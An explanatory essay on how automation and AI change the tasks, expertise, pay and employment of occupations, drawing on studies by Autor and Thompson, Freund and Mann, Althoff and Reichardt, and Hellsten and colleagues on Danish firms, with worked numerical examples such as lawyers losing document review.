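Autor and Thompson traced changes in tasks by comparing 1977 descriptions from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with 2018 descriptions from O*NET, the government database that replaced it. Because the two sources rarely describe the same task in the same words, Autor and Thompson used an OpenAI model to convert each description into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Similar tasks have similar numbers. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. They chose the cut-off for a close match after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

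File clerks, for example, stopped operating keypunch machines. The tasks they lost made up 13 per cent of the 1977 list and scored 1.77 below its average, so losing them raised the occupation's score by about 0.23 (0.13 × 1.77). The tasks they gained, such as entering data into a computer, made up only 5 per cent of the 2018 list but scored 5.3 below average. Adding them lowered the score by 0.28, so the job's depth stayed almost the same.

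### Which tasks go, and how many

Autor and Thompson applied these measures to 303 occupations that cover nearly all American employment. They could estimate the effect of a change in average expertise separately from the effect of a change in the number of tasks because the two changes are almost unrelated across occupations.

| Change in an occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
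| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 per cent | +3.3% | +14% |

Adding tasks to an occupation raises both pay and employment, as higher demand for its work would. Requiring more expertise also raises pay but lowers employment, as a smaller supply of qualified people would. An exposure score measures only the number of tasks at risk.

An occupation that loses only its easy tasks may see little or no rise in pay, because the lower pay that goes with having fewer tasks can offset the higher pay that goes with greater expertise. Losing easy tasks raised file clerks' expertise score by 0.23, which goes with about 3.4 per cent more pay on the paper's estimates for removed tasks. But they also lost 13 per cent of their tasks, which goes with about 3.0 per cent less pay. The second estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be zero.

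The employment result comes mostly from removed tasks. Employment did not clearly fall in occupations that added harder tasks, but the pay pattern holds for both removed and added tasks.

Changes in expertise also account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations. At the estimated rate, the expertise of the two groups of clerks would have had to diverge by about 2.7 standard deviations, more than the gap between janitors and electricians, to explain the whole difference in their pay growth. Either the measure misses much of what changed in these jobs, or other factors also affected their pay.

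These are only correlations so far, and a third factor might change both an occupation's pay and its tasks. Autor and Thompson therefore looked for a change in tasks with a cause outside the occupation. They used the decline in routine tasks, which the routine-task hypothesis predicted. Routine tasks fell from 50 to 32 per cent of all tasks between 1977 and 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would change if the occupation lost every routine task it had in 1977. Their lecture slides, *Expertise* (2026), compare accounting clerks with payroll clerks, who had similar pay in 1980. Without routine tasks, average expertise would rise by about 2 standard deviations in the accounting job and fall by about 2 in the payroll job.

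As this calculation predicted, relative pay rose in occupations that stood to gain expertise and fell in those that stood to lose it. This helps to explain the old puzzle of why routine jobs shrank in number without a consistent fall in pay.

The evidence on employment is weaker. Across 300 occupations, the predicted change in expertise had no detectable relation to employment. A strong negative relation appeared only when Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had shrunk sharply, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They argue that the model does not fit these cases because it assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do. But a worker who wants to know how automation affects employment would want them included.

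The pay rise associated with the predicted change in expertise is nearly eight times what the measured change in expertise can explain. Errors in measuring expertise would produce such a gap, and so would some other advantage that these occupations shared.

### Other explanations for the clerks

Autor and Thompson concede that employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because demand was saturated, rather than because fewer people qualified. The model assumes that customers spend more in total on an occupation's work when it gets cheaper, but a company needs only one set of accounts, however cheap bookkeeping becomes.

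Suppose demand in the worked example is saturated enough that customers buy only 0.5 per cent more for each 1 per cent fall in price. When the easiest task is automated, pay would drop from $20 to $15 if all 200 workers stayed. If they can earn $20 elsewhere, about 27 leave, and pay returns to $20. Employment falls even though all the workers are still qualified. But pay ends up no higher than before, so saturation alone does not explain why accounting clerks earned more.

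A change in who does the job could explain the rest of the change in pay. If the least skilled clerks left first, average pay would rise even if no individual clerk got a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in the workforce from changes in what the same kind of worker earns. Both seemed to contribute, but the estimates were too imprecise to show how much. The census figures compare an occupation at two dates without following individual workers, so they cannot show what the clerks of 1980 went on to earn. They also do not record training, so they cannot show whether employers taught accounting clerks to handle harder problems or hired people who already could.

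Growing demand probably also raised the employment of inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that Amazon, which pioneered systems for managing stock, became the second-largest private employer in the United States. Online retail needed more warehouse workers whether or not the job had become easier. But growing demand alone should have raised pay, so the fall in pay is better evidence for the model than the rise in employment.

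The same caution applies to taxi drivers, another of their examples. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson said that knowledge of local streets had set drivers apart until satellite navigation replaced it. According to the slides, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew by 249 per cent between 1980 and 2018, compared with 49 per cent for most other occupations, and their pay rose more slowly than average. But most of that growth came after 2000, and ride-hailing apps brought in customers as well as drivers. The number of proofreaders, by contrast, fell by 60 per cent, while their pay rose by 44 per cent, about twice the general increase.

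Word scores based on written task descriptions can also mislead. Putting an inspection sticker on a car scores 2.4, well above the average task. Singing a cappella scores 11.3, while monitoring aircraft as they land, refuel and depart scores only 4.2. A physicist's task of devising procedures for testing materials scores low because each word in the description is common. Comparing an occupation with its own past cancels out some of these errors, but not an error in the score of a task that disappears.

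The slides also report a test on 1,295 workers who described their own jobs in a 2008 survey. People who used more expert language earned more, but among people in the same occupation with similar education and experience, the difference was about three-quarters smaller and barely distinguishable from zero. The measure seems to reflect differences between occupations more than differences between individuals within them.

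Other measures of expertise give some support. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, had language models rate tasks by the training and credentials they require, and the ratings were higher for occupations with higher pay and more education. They also report a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which used another independent measure and job adverts from 39 countries. It found that after the release of ChatGPT, advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise a job needed, but not where automation lowered it. This clearly matches the predicted rise in pay where jobs need more expertise, but does not show the predicted fall where they need less.

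The model's weakest assumption may be that one worker must do all the remaining tasks. Gans points out that firms reorganise jobs after automation, so a study that treats occupations as fixed can miss much of the effect on workers. After Cabot Bank divided the proof machine operator's job, the person removing staples no longer needed to know how to balance a deposit, although no machine had taken over the balancing. The model also simplifies by measuring all expertise on a single scale. A nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer, even if medicine and law need equal expertise. Hosseini and Lichtinger replace the scale with estimates of how long it takes to move between each pair of occupations.

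### Applying the model to AI

By 2026 Autor and Thompson had extended the argument to AI. They propose asking which of a job's tasks AI will take over, and whether these are the hard or the easy ones for that occupation. For senior programmers, writing standard code and fixing routine bugs are side tasks, so AI that does them should raise pay. Writing working code is the expert part of a junior programmer's job, so the model predicts lower starting pay for juniors and possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build but lack technical training enter the occupation.

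The extra jobs for beginners had not appeared by spring 2026. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite several studies in which employment and hiring of young workers fell in the most exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. This looks more like lower demand for beginners' work than a lower barrier to entry.

The direction of automation's effect on a job can also change over time. Software first took over the planning and pricing in warehouse work, leaving people to fetch and carry. Autor and Thompson note that Amazon is now trying to replace more than half a million of these jobs with robots, which could leave fewer, more technical and better-paid ones. They expect diagnostic AI to lower doctors' pay, and to raise nurse practitioners' pay if the law lets them take on more of the work. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and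 2050. If machines did everything better and more cheaply than people, no human expertise would be scarce, and being able to do hard tasks would no longer protect anyone's pay.

AI can also make a task easier without taking it over. A paralegal with an AI assistant may be able to draft documents that once needed a lawyer. Hosseini and Lichtinger add this possibility to the model and apply it to 19,265 tasks. In their simulations, lower barriers to entry narrow the pay gaps between occupations because more people can move into well-paid work. But AI saves the most time in occupations that need the most expertise, and few workers have close to the expertise needed to enter them, so on balance the gaps widen. This result depends on language models' ratings of how much AI helps, which are hard to check.

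Thompson told MIT Sloan that employers can more easily manage the change when a job becomes more expert and needs fewer people, because they can choose not to replace workers who leave. Cabot Bank did this with its exceptions clerks. A job that becomes less specialised is harder to manage because lower pay damages morale and makes recruitment more difficult.

Leaving posts empty does not produce experienced workers, and Autor and Thompson point out that firms cannot all hire people who learned the work elsewhere. If AI takes over the tasks beginners used to learn on, they expect apprenticeships, residencies and simulators to provide the practice, as long as experienced workers are valuable enough to justify the cost. Some existing schemes of this kind pay trainees nothing and others charge them a fee, so trainees bear much of the cost, as Becker predicted for general skills.

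## Lawyers and other professionals whose tasks language models can do

Junior associates at law firms have traditionally spent much of the week reviewing documents, and language models can now do a lot of that work. In a 2025 *Financial Times* article, O'Connor and Burn-Murdoch quoted an optimistic view, in line with the complementarity argument, that firms could use associates "more efficiently on other things", such as talking to clients and doing more sophisticated legal work.

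The argument may hold for one associate and not for another. If a language model takes over contract review, an associate who reads contracts faster and more accurately than anyone else loses the work they were best at, while a slower reader who gets on well with clients gets rid of a chore. Freund and Mann (2025) built a model around this difference in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, and their revised version (2026) also lets prices adjust across the whole economy.

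In this model, a worker is specialised in a task if they are better at it than at other tasks, whatever their general ability. One lawyer can be better at contracts and another at negotiation, with neither ranked above the other, whereas the expertise model ranks all tasks and workers on one scale. Whenever AI takes over a task, workers have fewer kinds of work left, so their jobs become narrower but not necessarily deeper.

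### Two lawyers with the same job

Each worker in the model does all the tasks in an occupation that machines do not. Each task has a weight, which is the share of working time it takes. Leaving out year-to-year luck, a worker's pay in an occupation is

w = μ + Σ A_τ × s_τ

where w is the logarithm of pay, A_τ is the weight of task τ, and s_τ is the worker's skill in it, also in logarithms. The remaining part, μ, is common to everyone in the occupation. On this scale a difference of 0.10 is roughly 10 per cent.

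When AI takes over a task, workers divide the time they gain among their other tasks in proportion to the old weights. In Freund and Mann's example, the first of five tasks, which had a weight of 0.2, disappears. The other four had a total weight of 0.8, so dividing each of their weights by 0.8 gives the new weights.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
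| Weight after | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The resulting change in an individual's pay, which Freund and Mann call the job-transformation effect, is

A\* × (Σ A′_τ × s_τ − s\*)

where A\* is the old weight of the automated task, s\* is the worker's skill in it, and A′_τ are the new weights of the remaining tasks. The term in brackets is the gap between the worker's skill in what remains and their skill in what has gone.

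Suppose task 1 is document review. One lawyer has a skill of 1.0 in document review and 0.5 in every other task. Another has 0.2 in document review and 0.8 in every other task.

| | Document specialist | Client specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in document review | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Skill in other tasks | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Skill part of pay before | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Skill part of pay after | 0.50 | 0.80 |
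| Change | 0.2 × (0.5 − 1.0) = −0.10 | 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +0.12 |

The client specialist used to earn about 8 per cent more than the document specialist and now earns about 35 per cent more. Both lawyers would have the same exposure score because they have the same job. In the formula, exposure determines the size of the effect, and relative skill determines whether it is a gain or a loss.

General ability does not protect anyone from this effect. A lawyer with a skill of 1.0 in every task gains nothing, while a weaker lawyer with a skill of 0.1 in document review and 0.4 in every other task gains 0.06. The stronger lawyer still earns far more.

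Task 2 has a weight of zero before and after automation, so in the model people can do more of what they already did but gain no new tasks. If associates at a firm never met clients, automating document review would not give them any client work in this model. The optimistic view in the *Financial Times* therefore depends on associates already doing some of the better work, or on the firm redesigning the job.

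Automation can also bring new people into an occupation. Freund and Mann compare law with a second occupation that AI does not affect, where tasks 2, 3 and 4 have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A person might have a skill of 0.9 in tasks 3 and 4, 0.6 in tasks 2 and 5, and 0 in document review. If μ is the same in both occupations, this person's skills are worth 0.75 in the second occupation and 0.63 in law. After AI takes over document review, they are worth 0.79 in law, so the person has a reason to switch to law.

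### Estimating skills that nobody measured

To apply the formula to real workers, Freund and Mann needed the weight of every task in every occupation and each worker's skill in every task. No survey records either in enough detail.

The analysis started with 18,796 task descriptions from O*NET, the US government database of occupations. A language model listed the skills each task needs, and a clustering algorithm grouped tasks with similar requirements. For example, sanding a rough wall and greasing the moving parts of a railway signal are in the same cluster because both need basic dexterity and attention to detail. This produced 38 clusters, such as "Processing and Analyzing Records". Another language model then estimated how workers in each of 93 groups of occupations divide their time among the clusters. Workers spend more than half their time on a single cluster in only two occupations,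 so nearly every job combines different kinds of task.

To check a language model's estimates of how people spend their working day, Freund and Mann used the same method to predict the answers to a 2012 German survey in which workers reported their own time use. Within an occupation, the average correlation between predicted and reported answers was 0.54. It was lowest for three groups of clerks, partly because many of them reported "programming", which in German could also mean using a computer. Clerical jobs are also among the most exposed to language models, so the weights are least certain for jobs where the projections matter most.

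The skill estimates are based on which jobs people chose and what they earned, using a US survey that followed 6,033 people from 1979 to 2018. Suppose software engineers only write code, while economists write both code and prose. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code. Once that is known, their pay as an economist shows how well they write. If they have only been an economist, their choice of job suggests that they were not good enough at coding to prefer engineering.

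People also stay in jobs because moving is expensive or risky, but the model leaves out these barriers. It therefore tends to treat reluctance to move as a sign that a worker's skills closely match the job. Freund and Mann acknowledge that this probably makes skills look more specialised than they are, which would exaggerate both gains and losses.

Using task weights from before and after 2000, the model reproduces two well-known trends from the earlier computerisation of routine work: social skills became more valuable, and employment grew in low-paid and high-paid jobs while it shrank in between. This is encouraging, but the skill estimates use pay records from both periods, so the result shows that the model can fit past changes, which is easier than predicting them.

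The model fits employment better than pay. Freund and Mann report a correlation of 0.94 between actual and modelled employment shares, but 0.49 for average pay by occupation. Differences between occupations account for 30 per cent of the variation in actual pay and 13 per cent in the model. Too much of the model's pay variation is therefore between people in the same occupation, and its main findings are about those differences.

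### Projected winners and losers

The 2025 version examines a scenario in which AI takes over all processing and analysis of records. Average pay rises most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people who held those jobs beforehand lose on average, and lose more where exposure is higher. The averages rise because people who were best at records leave for jobs that pay them less, and people with other strengths replace them. Many of those who stay gain because they spend more time with customers or coordinating work. The lawyers who stay and gain are mostly those whose strengths are communication and negotiation.

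Average pay alone can give the false impression that AI has helped the people in these occupations, because automation also changes who works in them. The error is likely to be larger for AI than it was for industrial robots, because automating records moves more workers between occupations. In the model's estimates, people differ little in their skill at the physical work that robots took over, but much more in their skill at handling records.

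The 2026 version automates part of every cluster, in proportion to how many of its tasks language models could fully take over. It has three main results:

- People in moderately exposed occupations gain on average, while those in highly exposed ones lose.
- Social skills and skilled manual work become more valuable, and analytical skills less valuable.
- Low earners gain slightly more than high earners.

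All three depend on the job-transformation effect. People tend to choose occupations that suit their strengths. In a moderately exposed job, AI mostly takes over side tasks and leaves people more time for what they do best. In a highly exposed job, it takes over the main task, often the one that drew them to the occupation. When the model holds the weights fixed, moderate exposure no longer brings a gain.

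Outcomes again vary widely around the averages. The biggest gains and the biggest losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. In the 2025 version, the losers mostly left, but in the revision many stay because the jobs they would otherwise move to have also become less rewarding for them. A lawyer who excels at reviewing documents might consider a job in compliance or contract administration, but AI can do much of that work too.

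The advantage to low earners is small, with average gains of at most about 3 per cent at any point on the pay scale. Analytical skills are more common among high earners, so a fall in the value of those skills narrows the pay gap. *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, from the Berlin research institute RFBerlin, uses a different model and has a similar result. In that model, language models raise total real income by about 8.7 per cent, and the income of people who did not finish high school by about 9.3 per cent. But it shows larger differences between occupations if workers cannot easily change jobs.

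### What changes if workers can learn

Freund and Mann assume in their model that people's skills never change, mainly to keep the estimation manageable, and suggest reading the results as a projection for three to five years. The results were similar in a version where people become more productive after a year in an occupation. But everyone who stays in an occupation improves automatically in that version, so it does not show whether a document specialist could learn to deal with clients.

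The formula can still show what such training would be worth. Before automation, raising the document specialist's skill in all the other tasks by 0.1 would have increased pay by 0.08, because those tasks took up 80 per cent of the job. Afterwards, the same training increases pay by 0.10, a quarter more, which illustrates the complementarity argument. In this example, the increase would exactly restore the specialist's old pay.

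But the specialist would probably have to pay for the training. In Freund and Mann's model, as in Becker's account of general training, firms pay workers the full value of what they add, so a law firm would gain nothing from teaching an associate to handle clients. Real firms may keep part of the gain, but the model does not allow for this.

In the model in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026), workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal) and improve on the job by doing tasks somewhat beyond their current level. They learn nothing from tasks they have already mastered and little from very hard ones. AI can speed up a task, take it over, or simplify it by lowering the skill it requires. Simplification makes a task easier to do straight away but leaves beginners less to learn from it. In the main scenario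 these two effects nearly cancel out, and simplification lowers average pay by about 3 per cent.

Here too, workers pay for learning by accepting lower wages in occupations that teach more. But they cannot bargain for more instructive tasks within a job, because the firm decides how they spend their time and nobody can enforce a promise about it. The firm therefore chooses whatever is most productive now. For example, a law firm might let AI draft a contract even if an associate would learn more by drafting it.

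Althoff and Reichardt project much larger changes in pay than Freund and Mann do. With moderate AI progress, average pay rises by 28 per cent, and the ratio of high pay (the 90th percentile) to low pay (the 10th) falls by 24 per cent. The ratio falls because simplification lets less skilled workers do jobs that were previously beyond them; without it, inequality would rise slightly. But when Althoff and Reichardt added the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, average pay rose by only 0.3 per cent, though the ratio still fell by 15 per cent. On these figures, nearly all of the average gain depends on whether people can start using AI at low cost, which depends partly on training.

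The two models give opposite projections for social skills. Freund and Mann project that these skills will become more valuable, because they matter more once AI does the analytical work. Althoff and Reichardt project that they will become less valuable, with verbal skills losing the most, because AI also makes tasks that need these skills easier. They also project that a law degree will lose value relative to degrees in engineering or architecture. A lawyer who is good with clients could still do better than other lawyers, even if the legal profession does worse than other professions. But an associate deciding whether to invest in client skills cannot rely on either projection. Manual skills may hold their value according to both models, but both leave out the possible effects of robots.

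Job adverts give some evidence that jobs exposed to AI are requiring less specialist expertise. Althoff and Reichardt scored the expertise in adverts by their share of specialist words, following Autor and Thompson. Before 2022, scores for occupations that AI was likely to simplify followed the same trend as others. By early 2026, an occupation one standard deviation higher on predicted simplification had an expertise score about 0.4 standard deviations lower. Two other measures of skill in the adverts moved the same way. Adverts cover only new hires, and employers may now use AI to write them, but the result counts against the idea that professionals who lose tasks to AI generally move into more expert work.

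### Exposure ratings from 2023

Freund and Mann's scenarios depend on ratings that are several years old. The ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), in which people and GPT-4 judged how far language models could automate each task in O*NET, on five levels from none to full. In the 2025 version of their model, Freund and Mann convert the levels to numbers between 0 and 1 and average them within each cluster of tasks. Processing and analysing records scores 0.66, compared with an average of 0.38 for all clusters.

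Other ratings would predict different losers. Michael Webb's 2019 measure, which compares task descriptions with the text of AI patents, rates scientific analysis of natural phenomena as the most exposed cluster and processing records as close to average. Webb counted all kinds of neural networks as AI, while Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models. Two technologies that replace the same amount of work in different tasks harm different people, so a forecast of who loses can be wrong even if it gets the total amount of automation right.

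Even a perfect exposure rating would measure only what AI can do. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that exposure does not establish whether a firm will adopt the technology, give it a particular task or dismiss anyone. For example, a language model may be able to draft a contract, but a law firm might still give the work to an associate if the client insists.

Exposure still helps show where jobs may change. Freund and Mann cite a PwC finding that the mix of skills employers ask for was changing 66 per cent faster in the most exposed occupations, such as financial analysts, than in the least exposed, such as physical therapists. They describe exposure as potential for change, and telling who would benefit requires information about individual workers' skills.

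Althoff and Reichardt account for the age of the ratings by comparing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, under which the ratio of high to low pay falls by 13, 24 and 33 per cent respectively. But their task ratings also came from language models, including GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026. They assume that AI does automatable tasks 27 per cent more cheaply than people. That figure comes from earlier experiments and is probably much too low for late 2026.

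### When AI can do most of the job

The AI systems of late 2026 can do far more of a professional's job than the systems that people were rating in 2023. In Freund and Mann's 2026 projections, no occupation loses much more than half of its work, and moderately exposed occupations gain while highly exposed ones lose. More occupations may now move from the first group to the second, but the projections only compare different occupations in a single scenario. If AI takes over more work everywhere, prices and workers' alternatives also change, so the level of exposure at which gains turn into losses may change too.

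People who gain from one round of automation can lose from the next. Suppose the client specialist's skill of 0.8 in the remaining tasks is really an average: 1.2 in task 3, which is negotiation, and 0.4 in tasks 4 and 5. Losing document review still raises this lawyer's pay by 0.12. If AI then learns to negotiate, the change is

0.5 × (0.4 − 1.2) = −0.40

The second loss is more than three times the first gain, partly because negotiation had grown from 40 to 50 per cent of the job. Over both rounds the lawyer's pay falls by 0.28, or about 24 per cent. Training people for tasks AI cannot yet do is therefore a risky investment if the range of tasks AI can do is expanding quickly.

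Relative skill matters less if AI becomes equally good at every task. If AI took over half of each task, every task would keep the same weight in the remaining work, and the job-transformation effect would be zero for both lawyers. Their pay would change only through μ, the part common to everyone in the occupation. μ can rise because each lawyer produces more with AI, or fall because a smaller share of the revenue goes to people. In the 2026 version, μ also depends on the price of legal work, and therefore on how much more of it clients buy when the price falls.

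The common part also becomes more sensitive as people's share of the work shrinks. In the 2025 version, the change in μ is proportional to

α / (L − α)

where L is labour's share of the value an occupation produces and α is the part of that share that belongs to the automated task. Legal occupations have the highest labour share of any group, at about 0.75. If AI takes over tasks worth 0.15 each, the ratio is 0.25 for the first task and 1 for the fourth. Other things equal, the fourth task therefore has four times as much effect on everyone's pay, upwards or downwards. The formula has no answer for the fifth task, which would leave nothing for a lawyer to do.

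Long before that point, firms would probably redraw the jobs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* represents a job's wage bill as a rectangle, with the skill the job requires as its height and the time it takes as its width. A firm that gives one person both hard and easy tasks pays the rate for the hard ones all day. If AI shortens the easy tasks, the firm wastes less money by combining them with skilled work. For example, a partner who wouldn't spend a week reviewing documents might spend an hour checking an AI's review, and would then need an associate less.

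Freund and Mann's model can project how much an associate's skills will be worth, but not whether law firms will still want as many associates. Each firm in the model employs one worker, and everyone who loses out in one occupation either stays at lower pay or finds work in another.

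## Danish firms that bought automation machinery

Freund and Mann's model projects what workers' skills would be worth after automation, but it cannot show what real employers then ask for. *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand* (Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder, 2026) comes closer by using company accounts, job adverts and government registers of workers to follow Danish firms before and after they bought new machinery.

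### Finding the firms that automated

Firms do not usually report when they automate, so Hellsten and colleagues looked for jumps in spending on machinery. They counted a firm as automating in the year of its largest machinery investment, if that investment was more than four times the firm's yearly average and more than €15,000. By this measure, 4,982 of 16,289 firms (31 per cent) automated between 2008 and 2021. On average, their stock of machinery roughly doubled between three years before the investment and three years after it.

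This definition doesn't require the machine to work by itself. As a check, Hellsten and colleagues looked at what the firms imported around the same time, and most of it was equipment that works by itself, such as computer-controlled lathes and industrial robots. But only 27 per cent of the automating firms were manufacturers, and a third were wholesalers or retailers, so the events probably range from a new production line to a modest piece of warehouse equipment.

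The adverts came from Jobindex, one of Denmark's largest job sites. A language model picked out the phrases that describe requirements, and a second one matched them by meaning to 15 categories of skill. These form three groups:

- Soft skills are general-purpose skills that people do not usually learn through formal education, such as cooperation and leadership.
- High-complexity hard skills, such as engineering and finance, usually take a degree to acquire.
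- Low-complexity hard skills, such as office administration and customer service, do not.

The main outcome is each group's share of all the skills that a firm's adverts mention.

Automating firms had higher revenue but fewer employees than other firms, so Hellsten and colleagues compared them with firms that would automate later. If one firm automated in 2013 and another in 2018, the second is used to estimate what might have happened to the first without the machines, but only until 2018. This is a form of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group, assuming that both would otherwise have changed in the same way. The two groups followed similar paths in the four years before automation, which supports the assumption. But firms choose when to buy machinery, and a new chief executive might order machines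 and rewrite the job adverts in the same year, in which case the machines might not have caused the change in the adverts.

### Changed jobs or a changed mix of jobs

After automating, a firm may ask for different skills in the same occupation, or it may recruit for different occupations. Hellsten and colleagues separated the two with a formula. Let w be an occupation's share of all adverts, and S the share of soft skills among the skills in that occupation's adverts. The change in the overall share of soft skills is then

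Σ (Δw × S) + Σ (w × ΔS) + Σ (Δw × ΔS)

where w and S are the values before automation, Δ marks the change afterwards, and Σ adds up all the occupations. The first term is the effect of a changed mix of occupations, and the second is the effect of changed requirements within them. The third is an interaction, which arises when an occupation's share of adverts and its requirements both change.

Suppose a firm places half of its adverts for supervisors and half for clerks. Soft skills make up 60 per cent of the skills it wants from supervisors and 40 per cent of those it wants from clerks, so the overall share is 50 per cent. After automation, 70 per cent of the adverts are for supervisors, and the soft-skill share rises to 65 per cent for supervisors but stays the same for clerks. The overall share rises by 7.5 percentage points. The shift towards supervisors contributes 4 points, the change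 in what the firm wants from supervisors contributes 2.5, and the interaction between the two contributes 1. Changes within occupations therefore account for a third of the total.

In the Danish adverts, this within-occupation part ranged from 14 per cent for high-complexity hard skills among managers and professionals to 39 per cent for low-complexity hard skills among administrative and service workers.

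These percentages compare the sizes of the three parts and ignore whether each part raised or lowered the overall share, so they are easy to misread. If soft skills in the example had instead fallen to 55 per cent of the skills the firm wanted from supervisors, changed requirements would have subtracted 2.5 points from the overall share and the interaction another 1 point. The share would have risen by only 0.5 points, yet the Danish method would still attribute a third of the change to requirements within occupations.

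The decomposition also has no comparison group, so it includes anything else that changed in Danish adverts over the three years before and after automation. It still shows that a study tracking only the number of people in each occupation would miss a substantial part of the change in skills.

### Results by group

The comparison with later automators gives better evidence of what automation itself changed. The estimates for skills cover 3,571 firms, and those for employment and training cover 1,847.

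| | Managers and professionals | Administrative and service workers | Production and elementary workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | 33,747 | 10,497 | 13,707 |
| Within-occupation part of skill change | 14–34% | 31–39% | 27–35% |
| Soft skills as a share of skills in adverts | +8 points | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hiring | Fell | Little change | Fell |
| Employment | Little change | Fell | Fell |
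| Courses per 100 workers | No clear change | No clear change | +5 |

Elementary workers are people in jobs that need little training, such as labourers and cleaners.

Before automation, soft skills made up 43 per cent of the skills listed in job adverts for managers and professionals. Automation raised that share by about 8 percentage points. Hellsten and colleagues calculate that their test had an 82.5 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size, which implies a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13 points. The increase also appears within narrower occupations, including chief executives and business professionals, so it does not come only from firms recruiting for different kinds of management job.

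This is weak evidence that the jobs became deeper. Most of the increase came from social skills and from personal qualities, a category whose most common words include "independent", "flexible" and "positive". A firm may well need managers who can coordinate people around new machines, but most applicants would call themselves flexible, so asking for that quality may reveal little about the job. Demand for high-complexity hard skills, the group closest to specialist expertise, did not clearly change. The number of skills per advert did not clearly change either, so managers' adverts contained a different mix of skills rather than a longer list.

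The average experience of managers and professionals rose by 1 per cent after firms automated, which Hellsten and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater expertise. The rise is only marginally significant and amounts to about three months on an average of about 25 years. Firms also hired fewer managers and professionals after automating. New recruits usually have less experience than existing staff, so lower hiring could raise the average without any change in what the jobs require.

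For production workers, automation had little visible effect on adverts but a clear effect on hiring. Across all occupations, employment in automating firms fell by about 8 per cent. Firms hired fewer people, while the number who left each year stayed about the same. Cabot Bank shrank its exceptions department in the same way. The people who lost out were those the firms would otherwise have hired, and the study does not follow them.

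Administrative and service employment also fell, although neither hiring nor departures changed much. Hellsten and colleagues suggest that some of these workers moved into professional jobs at the same firm. If so, firms got some of the skills they needed by reassigning existing staff, a change that job adverts would not show.

Retraining among production workers rises slightly after automation, by five courses a year per 100 workers from a base of nearly 50. The estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 9 or 10 courses.

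Part of the reason may be that firms had fewer workers. If a firm shrinks from 100 workers to 92 but still provides 48 courses a year, the rate rises from 48 to about 52 courses per 100 workers.

The figures also do not show that employers paid for the courses. They cover publicly funded adult education, and the register does not record whether the firm or the worker chose the course. Transport accounted for 23 per cent of the courses that production workers took in the year after automation, construction for 11 per cent and welding for 5 per cent. Training in welding may well help someone work with a new machine, but the link is less obvious for lorry driving.

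The finding on soft skills also depends on how the study identifies automation. It holds if the threshold for a jump in spending is three or five times the average instead of four, but disappears when Hellsten and colleagues identify automation from firms' machinery imports instead of their accounts. Importers are a particular kind of firm, so this does not refute the main result, but it makes it less certain that the result applies to automation in general.

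### What a job advert can show

Adverts describe the recruits a firm wants, not its existing staff, and they do not show whether the firm found such people or whether those recruits use the skills. Employers also leave out skills they take for granted. For example, a firm advertising for a lorry driver might ask for a friendly manner but not mention driving skills.

Adverts also represent some jobs better than others. Hershbein and Kahn (2018) cite an estimate that 60 to 70 per cent of American job openings were posted online in 2014. In the Danish data, managers and professionals account for 60 per cent of adverts but 50 per cent of hires, while firms post about half as many adverts per hire for production workers. The skill categories come from research on professional jobs and may miss the skills needed to operate a machine. Production adverts could therefore have stayed the same because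 the jobs did, or because the study did not measure what changed.

Employers also choose whether to ask for a skill or teach it. In the model that Bessen and colleagues use to explain job adverts, asking for a skill saves the cost of training but deters some applicants. The firm lists the skill only if

training cost saved > V × p / (1 − p)

where V is what a recruit is worth to the firm if it has to provide the training, and p is the chance that asking for the skill leaves the firm with no applicant. If the training costs 2,000 and V is 20,000, the firm lists the skill only if p is below about 9 per cent.

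This means that adverts can change even when jobs do not. When many people are looking for work, p is low and firms can ask for more skills. In American adverts, Bessen and colleagues found that employers list fewer skills when workers are scarce. Cheap training has a similar effect, because a firm that can send people on a publicly funded course has less reason to look for recruits who already have the skill. The Danish results for production workers show more courses but unchanged adverts, which is what this model would predict if the machines required new skills.

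### Evidence from the United States, China and Portugal

Studies of firms in three other countries help to show whether the Danish results are typical. None of these studies measures the number of tasks in a job, so they don't directly test whether jobs became narrower. A longer list of skills is weak evidence against narrowing, because a worker who does fewer kinds of task should usually need fewer skills.

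The American evidence gives the most support to the idea that jobs become more specialised. Bessen and colleagues studied 5,759 cases between 2014 and 2019 in which a firm sharply increased the share of its job adverts that sought software developers. They treated these as automation events because most involved software that automates business processes, such as keeping accounts or handling orders. They then compared these firms' adverts for other jobs with those of firms that had not yet made such an investment.

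After the investment, the average advert listed 0.32 more skills (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.46), a rise of only about 3 per cent from the earlier average of ten. More than half of the extra skills were in a category that mainly covers knowledge of particular technologies and industries. Pay offers rose by 8.7 per cent (4 to 13 per cent) after allowing for occupation, education and experience.

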